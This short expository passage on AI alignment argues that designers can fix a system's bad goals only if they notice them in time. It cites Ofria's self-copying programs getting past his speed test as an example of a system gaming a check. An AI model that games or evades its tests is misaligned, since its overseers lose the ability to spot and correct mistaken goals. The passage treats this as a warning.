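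The designers' main advantage over evolution is that they can notice a bad goal and correct it, but this also depends on noticing it in time. When Ofria's self-copying programs got past his speed test, he could try again because they couldn't affect anything outside his computer. If a system acts in the world, its designers' first clear sign of a mistaken goal may be something the system has already done.
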